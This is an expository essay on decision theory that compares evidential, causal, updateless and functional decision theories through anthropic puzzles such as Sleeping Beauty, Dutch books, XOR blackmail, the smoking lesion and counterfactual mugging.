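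Hitchcock designed bets meant to make a halfer lose $5 however the coin lands. Beauty stakes $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads at each awakening, all at even odds. But as Frank Arntzenius had pointed out in 2002, a halfer accepts the waking bet only if she follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT expects to lose it twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends halfers against Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

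Briggs also proved that, under some assumptions, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books. Let P(w) be the probability of world w judged from outside, N(w) the number of awakenings in it, and X(w) what Beauty gains there each time she takes a bet. Both kinds of agent accept a bet exactly when

the sum, over every w, of P(w) × N(w) × X(w)

is above zero. A thirder who follows CDT gets the factor N(w) from her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT gets it from the number of bets she expects to make. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at every awakening she can't tell apart, and that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin.

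### Coloured rooms

This result seems to give an EDT agent a simple fix, which is to adopt minimal SSA and be a halfer, but the fix works only if Beauty has exactly the same evidence each time she wakes. In a variant by Titelbaum, the researchers toss a second coin to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, three equally likely possibilities remain: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with blue on Monday. If she only rules out worlds in which she never sees red, her credence in heads falls to 1/3, although the paper's colour has nothing to do with the first coin. Briggs counts this instability against the halfer's rule. If Beauty also thinks that she would choose the same way on seeing blue, she expects to win twice on tails, so she is back to betting at 4:1.

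Some halfers say her credence in heads should stay at 1/2 in this variant. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) therefore uses a case where halfers and thirders should agree about what to believe. The researchers wake Beauty on both days, again erasing her memory in between. They toss one coin to decide whether Monday's room is white or black, and another to decide whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

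Before the experiment, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if one of the rooms is grey. In every white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if neither room is grey. He offers nothing in a grey room.

| Monday, Tuesday | Bet before the experiment | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
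| Black, white | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment is worth 1 to anyone, so she takes it. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the bottom row. Each of the other three rows has exactly one white awakening, so SIA and minimal SSA both give them credences of 1/3. The case is symmetric between white and black, so she expects to make the same choice in a black room. An EDT agent therefore values accepting at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4. She accepts, would reason the same way in a black room, and loses 2 for certain. A CDT agent counts only the bet in front of her. Its expected payout is (2/3) × 33 = 22, less than its price, so she refuses.

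Conitzer thinks the EDT agent has considered a biased sample of black rooms. She counts those in the middle two rows, where betting wins, but ignores the one in the bottom row, where betting loses, because she has ruled that row out. Conitzer thinks the halfer who follows EDT in the original Sleeping Beauty problem makes two mistakes that cancel out. She counts her act several times, and she fails to give extra weight to worlds with more awakenings. In the coloured rooms she still counts her act twice, but her credences no longer contain an error that offsets this.

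An EDT agent could avoid this result by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have some reason to think the side matters. Beauty might even know from a neurological examination that colour doesn't affect her decisions. The evidence also need not be strong. With these stakes, she accepts whenever her probability of betting in the other room is higher by more than a third, in absolute terms, if she bets in this one than if she doesn't (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.3).

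The same kind of loss can occur without memory loss. Conitzer replaces the two awakenings with two people, White and Black, who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. The researchers wake White alone or Black alone with probability 1/4 each, and both with probability 1/2. With the same bets, White and Black are certain to lose 2. Conitzer grants that it is less clear here that anyone is irrational, since rational people can do badly as a group. But in the usual examples of this, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the people have different preferences, whereas White and Black want exactly the same thing.

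Conitzer considers this a serious problem for EDT, but the updating could equally be at fault. If Beauty uses her prior to evaluate the policy of betting in white and black rooms, she includes all four rows, and the policy is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. An EDT agent who chooses this way refuses the bet and keeps her expected gain of 1 from the earlier bet. Minimal SSA removes worlds from the calculation, even though it appears to leave the prior unchanged, and here the world it removes contains a loss that she needs to count.

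### When minimal self-sampling is enough

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later studied when combining EDT with minimal SSA is optimal ex ante. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, reads their proof as having two conditions. The first is that other agents act exactly as the decision-maker does if, and only if, they are in exactly her epistemic situation. The second is that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own.

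The original Sleeping Beauty problem meets both conditions, because her two awakenings are indistinguishable and she has one bank balance. The coloured rooms violate the condition about matching acts, because she chooses alike in rooms she can tell apart. Game theorists use similar pairings. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study games in which a single player forgets what she has done. They compare the best ex ante plan with two kinds of equilibrium. One combines EDT with a generalised form of halving, and the other uses a generalised form of thirding.

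An equilibrium can still be worse than the best plan. For example, the copies in the red and blue rooms might each do the best they can given what the other does, yet miss a policy that would be better for both.

### The case for updating anyway

DiGiovanni defends the agent who combines EDT with SIA on the same grounds as the homeowner who pays for the termite letter. On Sunday, Beauty can see that the whole set of bets is sure to lose money. With a 10-cent sweetener, she would pay up to $4.85 to bind herself to taking only the Sunday bet. If she cannot bind herself, the sure loss is irrelevant once she is awake.

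He also denies that counting both factors is a mistake, since he sees no principled objection to it. Given what she knows on waking, the coin probably landed tails. If it did, her choice is matched by another just like it. Each is a separate reason to bet on tails. This argument will persuade only those who think that an agent has no reason to care about a plan she never adopted.

DiGiovanni's argument about belief is stronger. Only agents who follow EDT and care about their copies double count, so the proposed repair applies only to them. Under that repair, Beauty should be a thirder if she follows CDT and a halfer if she follows EDT. If she is unsure which theory is right, her credence in heads would presumably have to reflect that uncertainty. It would also have to change if she became more selfish. He finds it bizarre that her opinion about a coin should depend on how she thinks people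 ought to act, or on whose money she cares about.

He adds that SIA has a justification that doesn't mention decisions. The probability that I see some evidence x, given a world w, can be split into two parts:

P(I see x given w) = P(I exist given w) × the share of observers in w who see x.

If my chance of existing in a world was proportional to its number of observers, the product is proportional to the number who see x, which gives SIA. If I was certain to exist in any suitable world, only the share who see x matters, which gives a version of self-sampling that compares an agent with all observers. Both would make the agent 99% sure of X after reading the calculator. The derivation assumes that "I" could have been any observer in a world, and DiGiovanni accepts that a defender of minimal SSA can reasonably deny this.

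### Failures without updating, and with it

DiGiovanni also argues that an EDT agent who uses minimal SSA can fail by her defenders' own standard. Conitzer's coloured rooms are one example. In another, an agent enters a room with nine other people. God picks one of the ten at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if tails, all ten do. God then offers a deal to everyone in a red jacket. Suppose it pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails.

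Before the toss, accepting is a bad policy for her. She wins only if the coin lands heads and she is the one God picked, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. When she then finds herself in a red jacket, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 under minimal SSA, because somebody was going to get one however the coin landed. If she cares only about her own money, the deal is now worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = +$2 to her, and she takes it. Under SIA, her credence in heads is 1/11, the deal is worth about −$0.45, and she refuses.

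If she cared equally about all ten people and was sure they would choose alike, even minimal SSA would lead her to refuse, because she would count ten losses on tails. But the case shows that minimal SSA gives good results only when she counts her copies' acts and payoffs in full. If she counts fewer, the number of red jackets hardly affects her calculation, whereas an impartial agent who updates counts it twice.

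The example counts against minimal SSA as a rule for what to believe, but not against choosing a policy with the prior. An agent who evaluates the policy of accepting if she gets a red jacket from the standpoint before the toss finds that its expected value is −$0.25. DiGiovanni points out that if an agent follows updateless EDT, her choices don't depend on which of these rules shapes her beliefs. She could be a thirder about the coin and still bet on tails at only 2:1. This answers his complaint that beliefs shouldn't depend on decision theory, because the repair no longer changes her beliefs.

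SIA with EDT also has a consequence that is hard to accept even apart from Dutch books. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money reaches a charity. She can donate $10 now, or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also cheaply make copies of herself in exactly her present state of mind. She considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies. Under this plan, 1,001 people will have her evidence if the ticket wins, and only one will if it loses. Her SIA credence that it wins is therefore 10.01 / (10.01 + 0.99), or 0.91, so she expects the plan to raise $91 and prefers it to donating $10.

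By her prior, the ticket is worth $1, and making copies of herself doesn't affect the draw. Like John when he pays to rig the lamp, she is producing good news by changing who will receive it. DiGiovanni agrees that this is counterintuitive, but he considers it the same kind of behaviour as paying for the termite letter, which he also accepts. Someone who rejects EDT's answer to the letter has the same reason to reject this one. Under minimal SSA, her credence that the ticket wins stays at 1%, and she donates the $10.

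### Functional decision theory with updating

These calculations don't require the agent to treat her choice as evidence. Hebbar argues in *Operationalizing FDT* that the double counting arises because one decision "takes credit" for the acts of many agents, and FDT allows this too. Suppose an FDT agent updates on her calculator's display and then considers the case where her function returns "bet" for the input "true". All the copies who see "true" run the same function, so in that case they all bet. Her credence in X is 99% whichever output she considers, and she gets +$0.88N, as under EDT.

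| | Most she would risk to win $1 on X | Most she would risk to win $1 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, updating with SIA | $99 | $2 |
| EDT, updating with SIA | $9,801 | $4 |
| FDT, updating with SIA | $9,801 | $4 |
| EDT or FDT, choosing a policy with the prior | $99 | $2 |

CDT avoids the problem because the agent counts only the results of her own bet, which is one reason Hebbar regrets having other objections to CDT. His logical do-operator requires an FDT agent to forget observations that depend on her choice, but that doesn't help here. The calculator's display doesn't depend on whether she bets, so she would keep it in mind and count it twice.

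Hebbar sees a remote chance that FDT has an elegant solution, but he doesn't know of one. For now he adopts the same fix he thinks EDT needs, which is never to update on observations. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it already does this, since the agent uses her prior whatever she observes. So FDT does better than ordinary EDT in the calculator case because the agent does not update, and an EDT agent who does not update does equally well.

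The repair changes her behaviour less than it might seem to, because her bets still come to fit the evidence, as in Dai's urn example. As Hebbar puts it, wagers take the place of updates. Christiano similarly thinks that updating describes part of what an EDT agent does when she calculates expected utility, and that she goes wrong if she also updates beforehand. Hebbar is less comfortable with the repair. He thinks it has strange consequences and calls it philosophically suspicious.

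### Proofs and calculators

Lukas Finnveden extends the argument from observations to mathematical proofs. Let Y1 and Y2 be independent mathematical statements, each with a prior of 50%, and let X be the claim that both are true. Of N copies of an agent, half try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Every copy that works on a true statement proves it, but no copy has time to work on both. One copy has just proved Y1, so her credence in X rises from 25% to 50%. She and every other copy with a proof are offered a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 if it is false.

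She thinks that the copies who prove Y2 are in a position just like hers and will choose as she does. If X is true, both halves have found proofs, and N copies win. If X is false, then Y2 must be false, so only her half has a proof, and N/2 copies lose. Under EDT, she values betting at

0.5 × $N − 0.5 × $0.75N = +$0.125N.

Before anyone starts work, the probability is 1/4 that everyone wins, 1/2 that half of them lose, and 1/4 that nobody finds a proof. Betting is then worth 0.25 × $N − 0.5 × $0.75N = −$0.125N. After the proof, she bets at odds of up to 2:1, when the right limit is 1:1. A bookie can offer her bets before and after the proof that ensure she never comes out ahead. In one version, she loses 30 cents if X is true, loses 10 cents if her own statement is true but X is false, and breaks even if her statement is false.

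This case has the same structure as Conitzer's example of two people with a shared bank account. Proving Y1 corresponds to waking in the white room, and proving Y2 to waking in the black one. The problem therefore doesn't depend on proofs, and two groups of scientists testing different physical hypotheses would face it too. It arises because she connects her choice with the choices of people who have learned something different. If she connected it only with the copies who proved Y1, she would bet at 1:1. Finnveden accepts that this makes the case against updating on proofs weaker than the case against updating on observations. He also sees no proof-based counterpart to the agent who copies herself when she wins the lottery.

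These examples require an agent who follows Hebbar's repair to distinguish observation from reasoning. She must not update on observations, but she has to update on at least some of her own reasoning, or she couldn't act on the result of an expected-utility calculation. A calculator's display counts as an observation and long division in her head counts as reasoning, so she is supposed to change her credence after doing the division but not after reading the display, even if both give the same answer with the same reliability. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether there is a better way.

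The boundary doesn't fully protect her either. Suppose all N copies work out X in their heads, and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time. If X is true, 0.99N of them conclude that it is, and if X is false, 0.01N do, as in the calculator bet. If she raises her credence to 99% because of her own arithmetic and then counts the copies who reached the same conclusion, she will again risk up to $9,801 to win $1. To avoid this, she would have to evaluate her choice from some point before she did the arithmetic, so she needs a rule for how much of her own thinking to set aside.

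## Evidential decision theory without updating, compared with functional decision theory

Levinstein and Soares attribute FDT's advantage over its rivals to subjunctive dependence. They argue that an FDT agent does better, for example against accurate predictors, because she considers everything that depends on her decision function. But in the calculator bet, the termite letter and the case of John's lamp, an EDT agent does equally well if she stops updating. If that were true in general, FDT's account of dependence would be unnecessary, and so would the troublesome step of supposing that false mathematical statements are true.

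### Choosing a policy by its news value

Updateless EDT has the agent adopt whichever policy π maximises

E(V given Policy = π),

where V is the utility of the outcome and all the probabilities come from her prior. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a 2017 essay by Demski, describes this as what you get if you ask an EDT agent to choose a policy as soon as she is born.

In this formula, unlike in ordinary EDT, the agent does not condition on what she has observed, and she conditions on her policy instead of a physical act. The change from acts to policies is enough to solve the cosmic-ray case, because a ray is no more likely to hit someone whose policy is to take $100 than anyone else.

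She still can't evaluate a policy she is certain she won't adopt. Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on the output of one's own algorithm "threatens to bring back" this difficulty, because a deterministic algorithm returns only one output. An FDT agent avoids it by setting the output variable instead of conditioning on it.

An updateless EDT agent can learn what she needs to know from statistics, by recording how people with different policies fare. An FDT agent has to know what would happen if her function returned something else, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she could find out. They conclude that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT".

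### Whether choosing a policy is always at least as good

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument that an agent who chooses a policy does better than one who conditions on her observations whenever the two methods disagree. The agent who chooses a policy can always act as if she had conditioned, because "do what I would do after conditioning" is one of the policies available to her, but an agent who conditions can't always act as if she had chosen a policy.

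In one example, a blackmailer can plant a virus that will cost a trader and himself $150 million each unless she pays him $100 million. He predicts her perfectly and plants the virus only if she will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a trader who conditions on its presence pays. The blackmailer foresees this and plants the virus, and she loses $100 million. A trader who compares policies sees that a policy of refusing costs her nothing, because the blackmailer never plants the virus if she would refuse.

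The argument is valid if both agents' policies are measured in the same way. Let π* be the best policy and πc the one that the conditioning agent in effect follows. Since πc is among the policies from which π* is chosen as the best, the value of π* can't be lower than that of πc. But this is true of any way of assigning values to policies, including a bad one.

Updateless CDT fails in a second version of the blackmail, where the blackmailer makes his forecast by studying a copy of the trader's original program. An updateless CDT agent pays because she reasons that no policy she adopts can physically affect the copy. An updateless EDT agent refuses because she treats her policy as evidence of what the copy will do. An FDT agent also refuses, because she regards herself and the copy as running the same function. To defeat this blackmailer, an agent must therefore take account of her connection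 with the copy as well as choose a policy. EDT's conditioning accounts for that connection as well as FDT's intervention does.

EDT's way of valuing policies has its own problem. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. If she doesn't go, she may meet a kitten and must decide whether to pet it. Suppose that:

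- 20% of people have the parasite: half of those who would pet a kitten, and 5% of those who would not;
- the parasite costs 100 if left untreated, the doctor costs 10, and petting a kitten is worth 5;
- someone who skips the doctor has an even chance of meeting a kitten.

An EDT agent who considers one act at a time expects to leave any kitten alone. If she meets one, leaving it alone will be good news about her health and will lower her expected loss to 5. If she doesn't meet one, her expected loss will stay at 20. Her expected loss from skipping the doctor is therefore 12.5, so she goes. An agent who conditions on her whole policy counts the good news immediately. A policy of skipping the doctor and leaving kittens alone has an expected loss of 5, so she stays at home.

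Her policy has no effect on whether she has the parasite. If the probability is held at 20%, skipping the doctor and leaving kittens alone has an expected loss of 20, and seeing the doctor loses much less. Everitt and colleagues' agent updates after each observation, but she chooses whether to see the doctor before she has observed anything, so an updateless EDT agent makes the same mistake. In this case, an EDT agent does worse by evaluating whole policies than by evaluating single acts.

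Soares and Fallenstein's argument therefore supports choosing without updating only if the agent already has a sound way to evaluate policies. EDT's method is sound when a policy gives no evidence about anything it cannot influence, or when that evidence is too weak to matter.

### Six cases compared

The table compares the two forms of EDT with FDT on the main cases. The last column gives the change that would make an ordinary EDT agent reach FDT's answer.

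| Case | EDT | Updateless EDT | FDT | What changes EDT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | one box | one box | one box | no change needed |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | one box | one box | not updating |
| Termite letter (XOR blackmail) | pay | refuse | refuse | not updating, or holding the termites fixed |
| John's lamp, with the threat of torture | pay | refuse | refuse | not updating, or holding the coin fixed |
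| Calculator bet | accept | decline | decline | not updating |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | refrain, if the lesion is correlated with the policy | smoke | holding the lesion fixed |

Updateless EDT and FDT agree on all three problems in MacDermott and colleagues' table, and on this longer list they differ only on the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues expected this, saying that the theories seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined.

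In the transparent boxes and calculator problems, intervening on the decision function doesn't help an agent who updates. In the letter and lamp problems, either intervening or not updating is enough. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about the letter, but their formula doesn't clearly imply this, because the answer depends on whether the homeowner conditions on the letter before or after she supposes that she pays.

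### A lesion or gene correlated with the policy

An updateless EDT agent can easily handle some versions of the smoking lesion. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, so that it changes how often they feel the craving but not how they respond to it. If 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it feel the craving, then 26% feel it overall. If smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent each time, a policy of smoking whenever she feels the craving gains her $260 on average and gives her no evidence about cancer. The tickle defence reaches the same result by having the agent update on the craving, while an updateless agent treats it as an input to her policy.

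The difficulty returns if the lesion influences which policy people adopt. Adopting the policy of smoking is then evidence of the lesion even before the agent has observed anything. With the usual stakes, she refrains if adopting it raises the probability of the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. She can't avoid this by evaluating the policy from an earlier standpoint, because the correlation is already in her prior.

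Demski's essay gives a more precise case of this kind. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, the others value it at −1, and all value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys every one, whether or not it smokes. The robots calculate using their own preferences but have no beliefs about what those preferences are, so they can learn their type only from their own actions.

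Suppose every robot also smokes at random one time in 1,000. According to a commenter's calculation, smoke-lovers who follow EDT will settle on smoking about 1.5 times in 1,000. At that rate, 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of those that don't. Since being destroyed means a loss of 100, the extra 10 percentage points of risk cancel the pleasure of smoking. Smoke-lovers who follow CDT smoke every time, are destroyed just as often, and enjoy themselves more. Demski says that not updating makes no difference to the EDT robots.

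The case is weaker than it looks, because robots that don't know their own preferences can also go wrong under CDT. Another commenter changes the payoffs so that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover who will be destroyed and −90 to one who won't. A smoke-lover that follows EDT infers from its choice that it is on the list to be destroyed, so it smokes and gains 10. One that follows CDT still thinks it has an even chance of being on the list, so it values smoking at −40 and refrains. A third commenter thinks that the CDT robot has made the best choice it could with the information it has. Demski himself calls the robots a bad design.

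*Operationalizing FDT* leaves the original lesion problem unresolved. Hebbar isn't sure that an agent with reasonable beliefs could face it, or that EDT is specified well enough to determine whether the agent would smoke.

A predictor who reads genes raises the same issue without any confusion about preferences. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, imagines a gene that is common among two-boxers. The predictor looks only for the gene, and he leaves the large box empty if he finds it. In this essay's version of Newcomb's problem, the large box holds $2,000 or nothing and the small one $1,000. Suppose that 90% of people with a policy of two-boxing have the gene, and 10% of people with a policy of one-boxing. An updateless EDT agent calculates:

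- One box: 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $2,000 + $1,000 = $1,200

She takes one box. The FDT agent takes both, because the gene doesn't depend on what her decision function returns, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability that she has the gene.

It isn't obvious that the FDT agent has chosen better. One-boxers leave $600 richer on average, and FDT's proponents rely on that kind of comparison in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Someone who takes one box there because one-boxers get rich will prefer updateless EDT's answer here, while someone who does so because the forecast depends on her reasoning will prefer FDT's.

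### A proof about burning ten dollars

Hebbar describes an agent who has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. This is a version of the termite letter without a letter. If she conditions on what she has proved, she expects to live if and only if she burns the money, so she burns it. She makes the same choice if she doesn't update on observations, because a proof isn't an observation.

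Hebbar considers four responses.

One is to deny that the case can arise. An agent who never updates on observations can't learn of the connection from a predictor's letter, so she would have to derive it by logic alone. It is hard to see how she could do that unless burning the money had some logical influence on her death. Hebbar notes the possible objection that if we can conceive of a case, our view of the right choice in it perhaps shouldn't depend on whether the case later proves impossible.

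Another response is to burn the money. Someone with strong evidential intuitions may think that the proof gives her an excellent reason to.

She might instead keep the money because, before she found the proof, she would have wanted to commit to keeping it. At that stage, burning it would have lost her money without giving her any evidence about how long she would live. This extends updatelessness from observations to mathematics. She had never heard of such commitments before she found the proof, so she has to honour one she never made. In a variant, she excludes her memories from her present state of belief, so that she can regard herself as having still been ignorant of the proof when she later adopted the policy.

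Finally, she might keep the money because burning it would not save her. Of the four responses, only this one requires an account of logical dependence. The case therefore distinguishes FDT from updateless EDT only if the agent sets aside her observations but not her proofs. If she sets aside both, she should keep the $10 under either theory.

### Replacing suppositions with credences

Bentham's Bulldog argues in an essay that FDT faces a dilemma, and that when a predictor's model is similar but not identical to the agent, there is no fact about what the model would have returned if the agent's function had returned something else.

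An obvious way to repair FDT is to use ordinary credences. The agent asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box", and how much if she learned that it returns "both". She can answer because she doesn't yet know which it returns. But she is then conditioning on her own policy and using her prior, so she is following updateless EDT. She takes one box against the gene-reader, and refrains from smoking if the lesion is correlated with her policy. (The essay says that learning she one-boxes would make her confident of having the gene, but the argument works only if it would make her confident of lacking it.) FDT now gives definite answers, but not the ones its proponents want.

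The essay then considers a narrower repair, under which the agent counts only the evidence her output gives about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she ignores it and smokes. But suppose an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, both damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so she refrains again. According to the essay, the proponents need a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't reduce to how well their outputs correlate, and there is no prospect of one.

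This shows that a correlation between outputs is not enough to define FDT, but it leaves open whether something else is. In Hebbar's graph, the algorithm that checks for the lesion influences the agent's choice, and no arrow leads from her choice back to it. If she cuts the links into her choice, as in his final recipe, she smokes, though he thinks it unclear whether she should cut them. *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, grants that FDT may be under-defined but proposes defined variants that are meant to serve the same purpose. It tests whether another process matches the agent's procedure on many different inputs. This test would also exclude the lesion-checker, which gives the same result whatever problem she faces. Both proposals use credences without collapsing into updateless EDT, but Hebbar's needs a graph with the right arrows, and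 the other needs the agent to find a match.

### Right answers for the right reason

Hebbar argues that a decision theory should formalise our real reasons for thinking a choice correct, so that it gives the right answer "for the right reason". For Hebbar, this is why we should want FDT's arrows even if updateless EDT gives the same answer in most cases and is easier to define.

He applies this to a CDT agent who would defect against her twin but could have bound herself in advance to cooperate. Such a commitment would get her the right result, but he doesn't think the commitment is the true reason to cooperate, or that defecting would be sensible just because she had forgotten to make one. One could say something similar about the termite letter. The updateless EDT agent refuses to pay because she would have chosen that policy beforehand. If the real reason to refuse is that paying does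 nothing about termites, then she has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

This requirement counts against updateless EDT only for people who already think in terms of influence. Hebbar says he is very uncertain whether his own intuitions are evidential or based on logical causation. A commenter finds his method inconsistent, because Hebbar later judges theories by whether their answers in particular cases seem right. The commenter suggests that if reasons are what matter, we should ask directly what it means for a decision to have good consequences.

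Hebbar's construction also weakens the reply. His FDT agent declines the calculator bet for the same reason as an updateless EDT agent, and she needs a further commitment to pay the stranger when he uses a piece of mathematics instead of a coin. Hebbar concedes that this further commitment may make the construction less appealing than a theory without it.

Demski's essay on smoking robots draws the opposite conclusion. He had thought XOR blackmail was the best argument for preferring CDT to EDT, but updateless EDT solves it. Since he thinks an agent should be updateless anyway, he no longer counts the case as a reason to prefer causal suppositions.

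### When causal and evidential reasoning coincide

Demski also worked on a more general explanation of why the two kinds of reasoning so often agree. If an agent could condition on every input to her decision, no misleading correlation between her act and the world would remain, and CDT and EDT would give the same answers. If she can't observe every input, EDT may lead her to the wrong choice, and CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that fuller knowledge would have screened off.

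The formal version assumes that each act has a probability above zero, that the agent's act depends only on her state of belief, and that she knows that state very accurately. Her observations therefore affect her act only by changing her beliefs. For a time, Demski thought that this settled how to evaluate an act, and that wherever the resulting theory did badly, updating was the cause.

Demski (2019) explains in *CDT=EDT=UDT* why he gave up this division. (UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.) He had supported it partly because of Dutch book arguments, which count against agents whose later choices conflict with their earlier ones. But CDT and EDT both produce such conflicts in other cases, so the arguments favour an updateless theory over both. He also found a case in which the assumption about probabilities fails. A perfect predictor simulates the agent facing two full transparent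 boxes, one with $1,000 and the other with $100. If the simulated agent takes only the $1,000 box, the predictor gives the real agent the same full boxes. Otherwise the predictor empties the $1,000 box first. An agent who sees two full boxes and is sure they are real can infer that she will take only the $1,000 box, so she gives two-boxing a probability of zero.

She can avoid this certainty by allowing that she may be the simulation. Suppose she updates on seeing the full boxes, follows CDT, and cares only about the real person's money. If she expects to take one box, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking one box is worth $1,000 in either case. Taking both is worth $100 if she is the simulation and $1,100 if she is real, for an average of $600. If she expects to take both, only the simulation sees full boxes, so she must be the simulation, and taking one box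 is again better for the real person. She therefore takes one box whatever she expected. This qualifies Soares and Fallenstein's claim that conditioning can't reproduce the choice of a policy, since here it can, as long as the agent allows that what she sees may be simulated.

Demski's title expresses the hope that CDT with the self-indication assumption, EDT with self-sampling, and updateless decision theory are equivalent. After a comment by Dai, he added a correction saying that they differ in how well an agent can coordinate with herself. Suppose a driver will pass two exits that look identical to her. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best policy is never to leave. But a driver who follows CDT and expects to leave whenever she sees an exit will infer that this must be the first. If she drove on, she would leave at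 the second and get 0, so she leaves now and gets 1. A driver who follows EDT takes driving on as evidence that she will drive past both. Demski has since noted that he no longer endorses the essay's direction, though he still accepts most of its specific observations.

Demski's earlier idea about missing inputs still helps to explain where updateless EDT and FDT differ. A gene or lesion that shapes an agent's policy is an input to her choice that she can't observe, and adopting an earlier standpoint doesn't reveal it. The proof about burning $10 is different, because it wouldn't influence her if she could return to a state in which she hadn't yet found it. Demski thought that such a state might not always be available to an agent who is uncertain about mathematics. She would then need FDT's kind of supposition only because she couldn't find a sufficiently ignorant prior.

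## Which prior an agent that does not update should use

An agent that updates can start with a poor prior and recover from it. Suppose two people wonder whether a bent coin lands heads three times in four or one time in four. One thinks the two options equally likely, and the other gives the heads-heavy option a credence of 1%. Each head multiplies the odds on that option by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. Once they have seen ten more heads than tails, their credences in it are nearly equal, at 99.998% and 99.8%.

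An agent who doesn't update before choosing may believe all of this too, but she still ranks her options using her initial credences. If those were poor, she can't count on evidence to outweigh them. Which prior she uses therefore matters a great deal, and philosophers have suggested several.

### Paying for a coin that fell tails

The stranger in counterfactual mugging asks for $100 because a coin fell tails, and would have paid $10,000 on heads if he had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Suppose he predicts perfectly. If h is her prior for heads, a policy of paying is worth

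h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. She pays whenever h is above 1/101, or about 1%. She does this although she knows that the coin fell tails and that she will never see the $10,000. As in the bomb case, what she knows about the outcome doesn't enter the sum. An agent who updates puts h at zero and keeps her money.

Suppose the stranger's offer depends on the composition of an asteroid instead of a coin flip. He would have paid the $10,000 if the asteroid had been mostly iron, and he asks for $100 if it is rock. Anna's prior for iron is 50% and Ben's is 0.5%. A probe lands and finds rock, and both accept the result. By her prior, Anna values a policy of paying at $4,950, so she pays. Ben values it at −$49.50, so he refuses. More probes would not bring them to act alike, even though they already agree about the asteroid. If they both updated on the result,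 they would both refuse.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes the stranger returning a week later with the same request about the same toss. For an agent whose prior for heads was one half, the calculation hasn't changed, so she pays again. If he came every week for a year, she would hand over $5,200, and each of the 52 payments would have an expected value of $4,950 under her prior.

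### What her evidence can still change

In most decisions the prior does much less harm than this, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Yudkowsky describes learning in these terms in a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He says an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as her past self would have wanted.

Evidence can change her answer even in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which, by her prior, 99% of the coins have tails on both sides and the rest are fair. Her prior for heads is then 0.5%, so she would refuse to pay. Now suppose someone else tosses the coin before the stranger does, and it lands heads, which a two-tailed coin can't do. If the stranger predicts how she would respond after seeing that first toss, her best policy is to pay when it lands heads, because among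 the worlds where it does, her prior divides equally between heads and tails on the second toss.

A clear photograph of the second toss would make no difference to her, because it would show whether she is in the situation where she would pay or the one where she would collect. Evidence can affect her choice only if it is the same in both situations. Ben might therefore pay after all if a survey found that half of all similar asteroids were iron, provided the stranger took the survey as given in his prediction, but nothing Ben learns about this particular asteroid will lead him to pay.

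*Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay on the mathematical version of the problem, turns this into a rule. In its example, the agent would receive $2 on one result and must pay $1 on the other, and she can see a clue first that is right 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the clue favours the result that would have rewarded her is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. The second figure assumes that the clue stays the same when the predictor considers what she would do if the result were different. The essay concludes that she should update as far as she can on whatever the predictor holds fixed, and choose a policy only for the rest.

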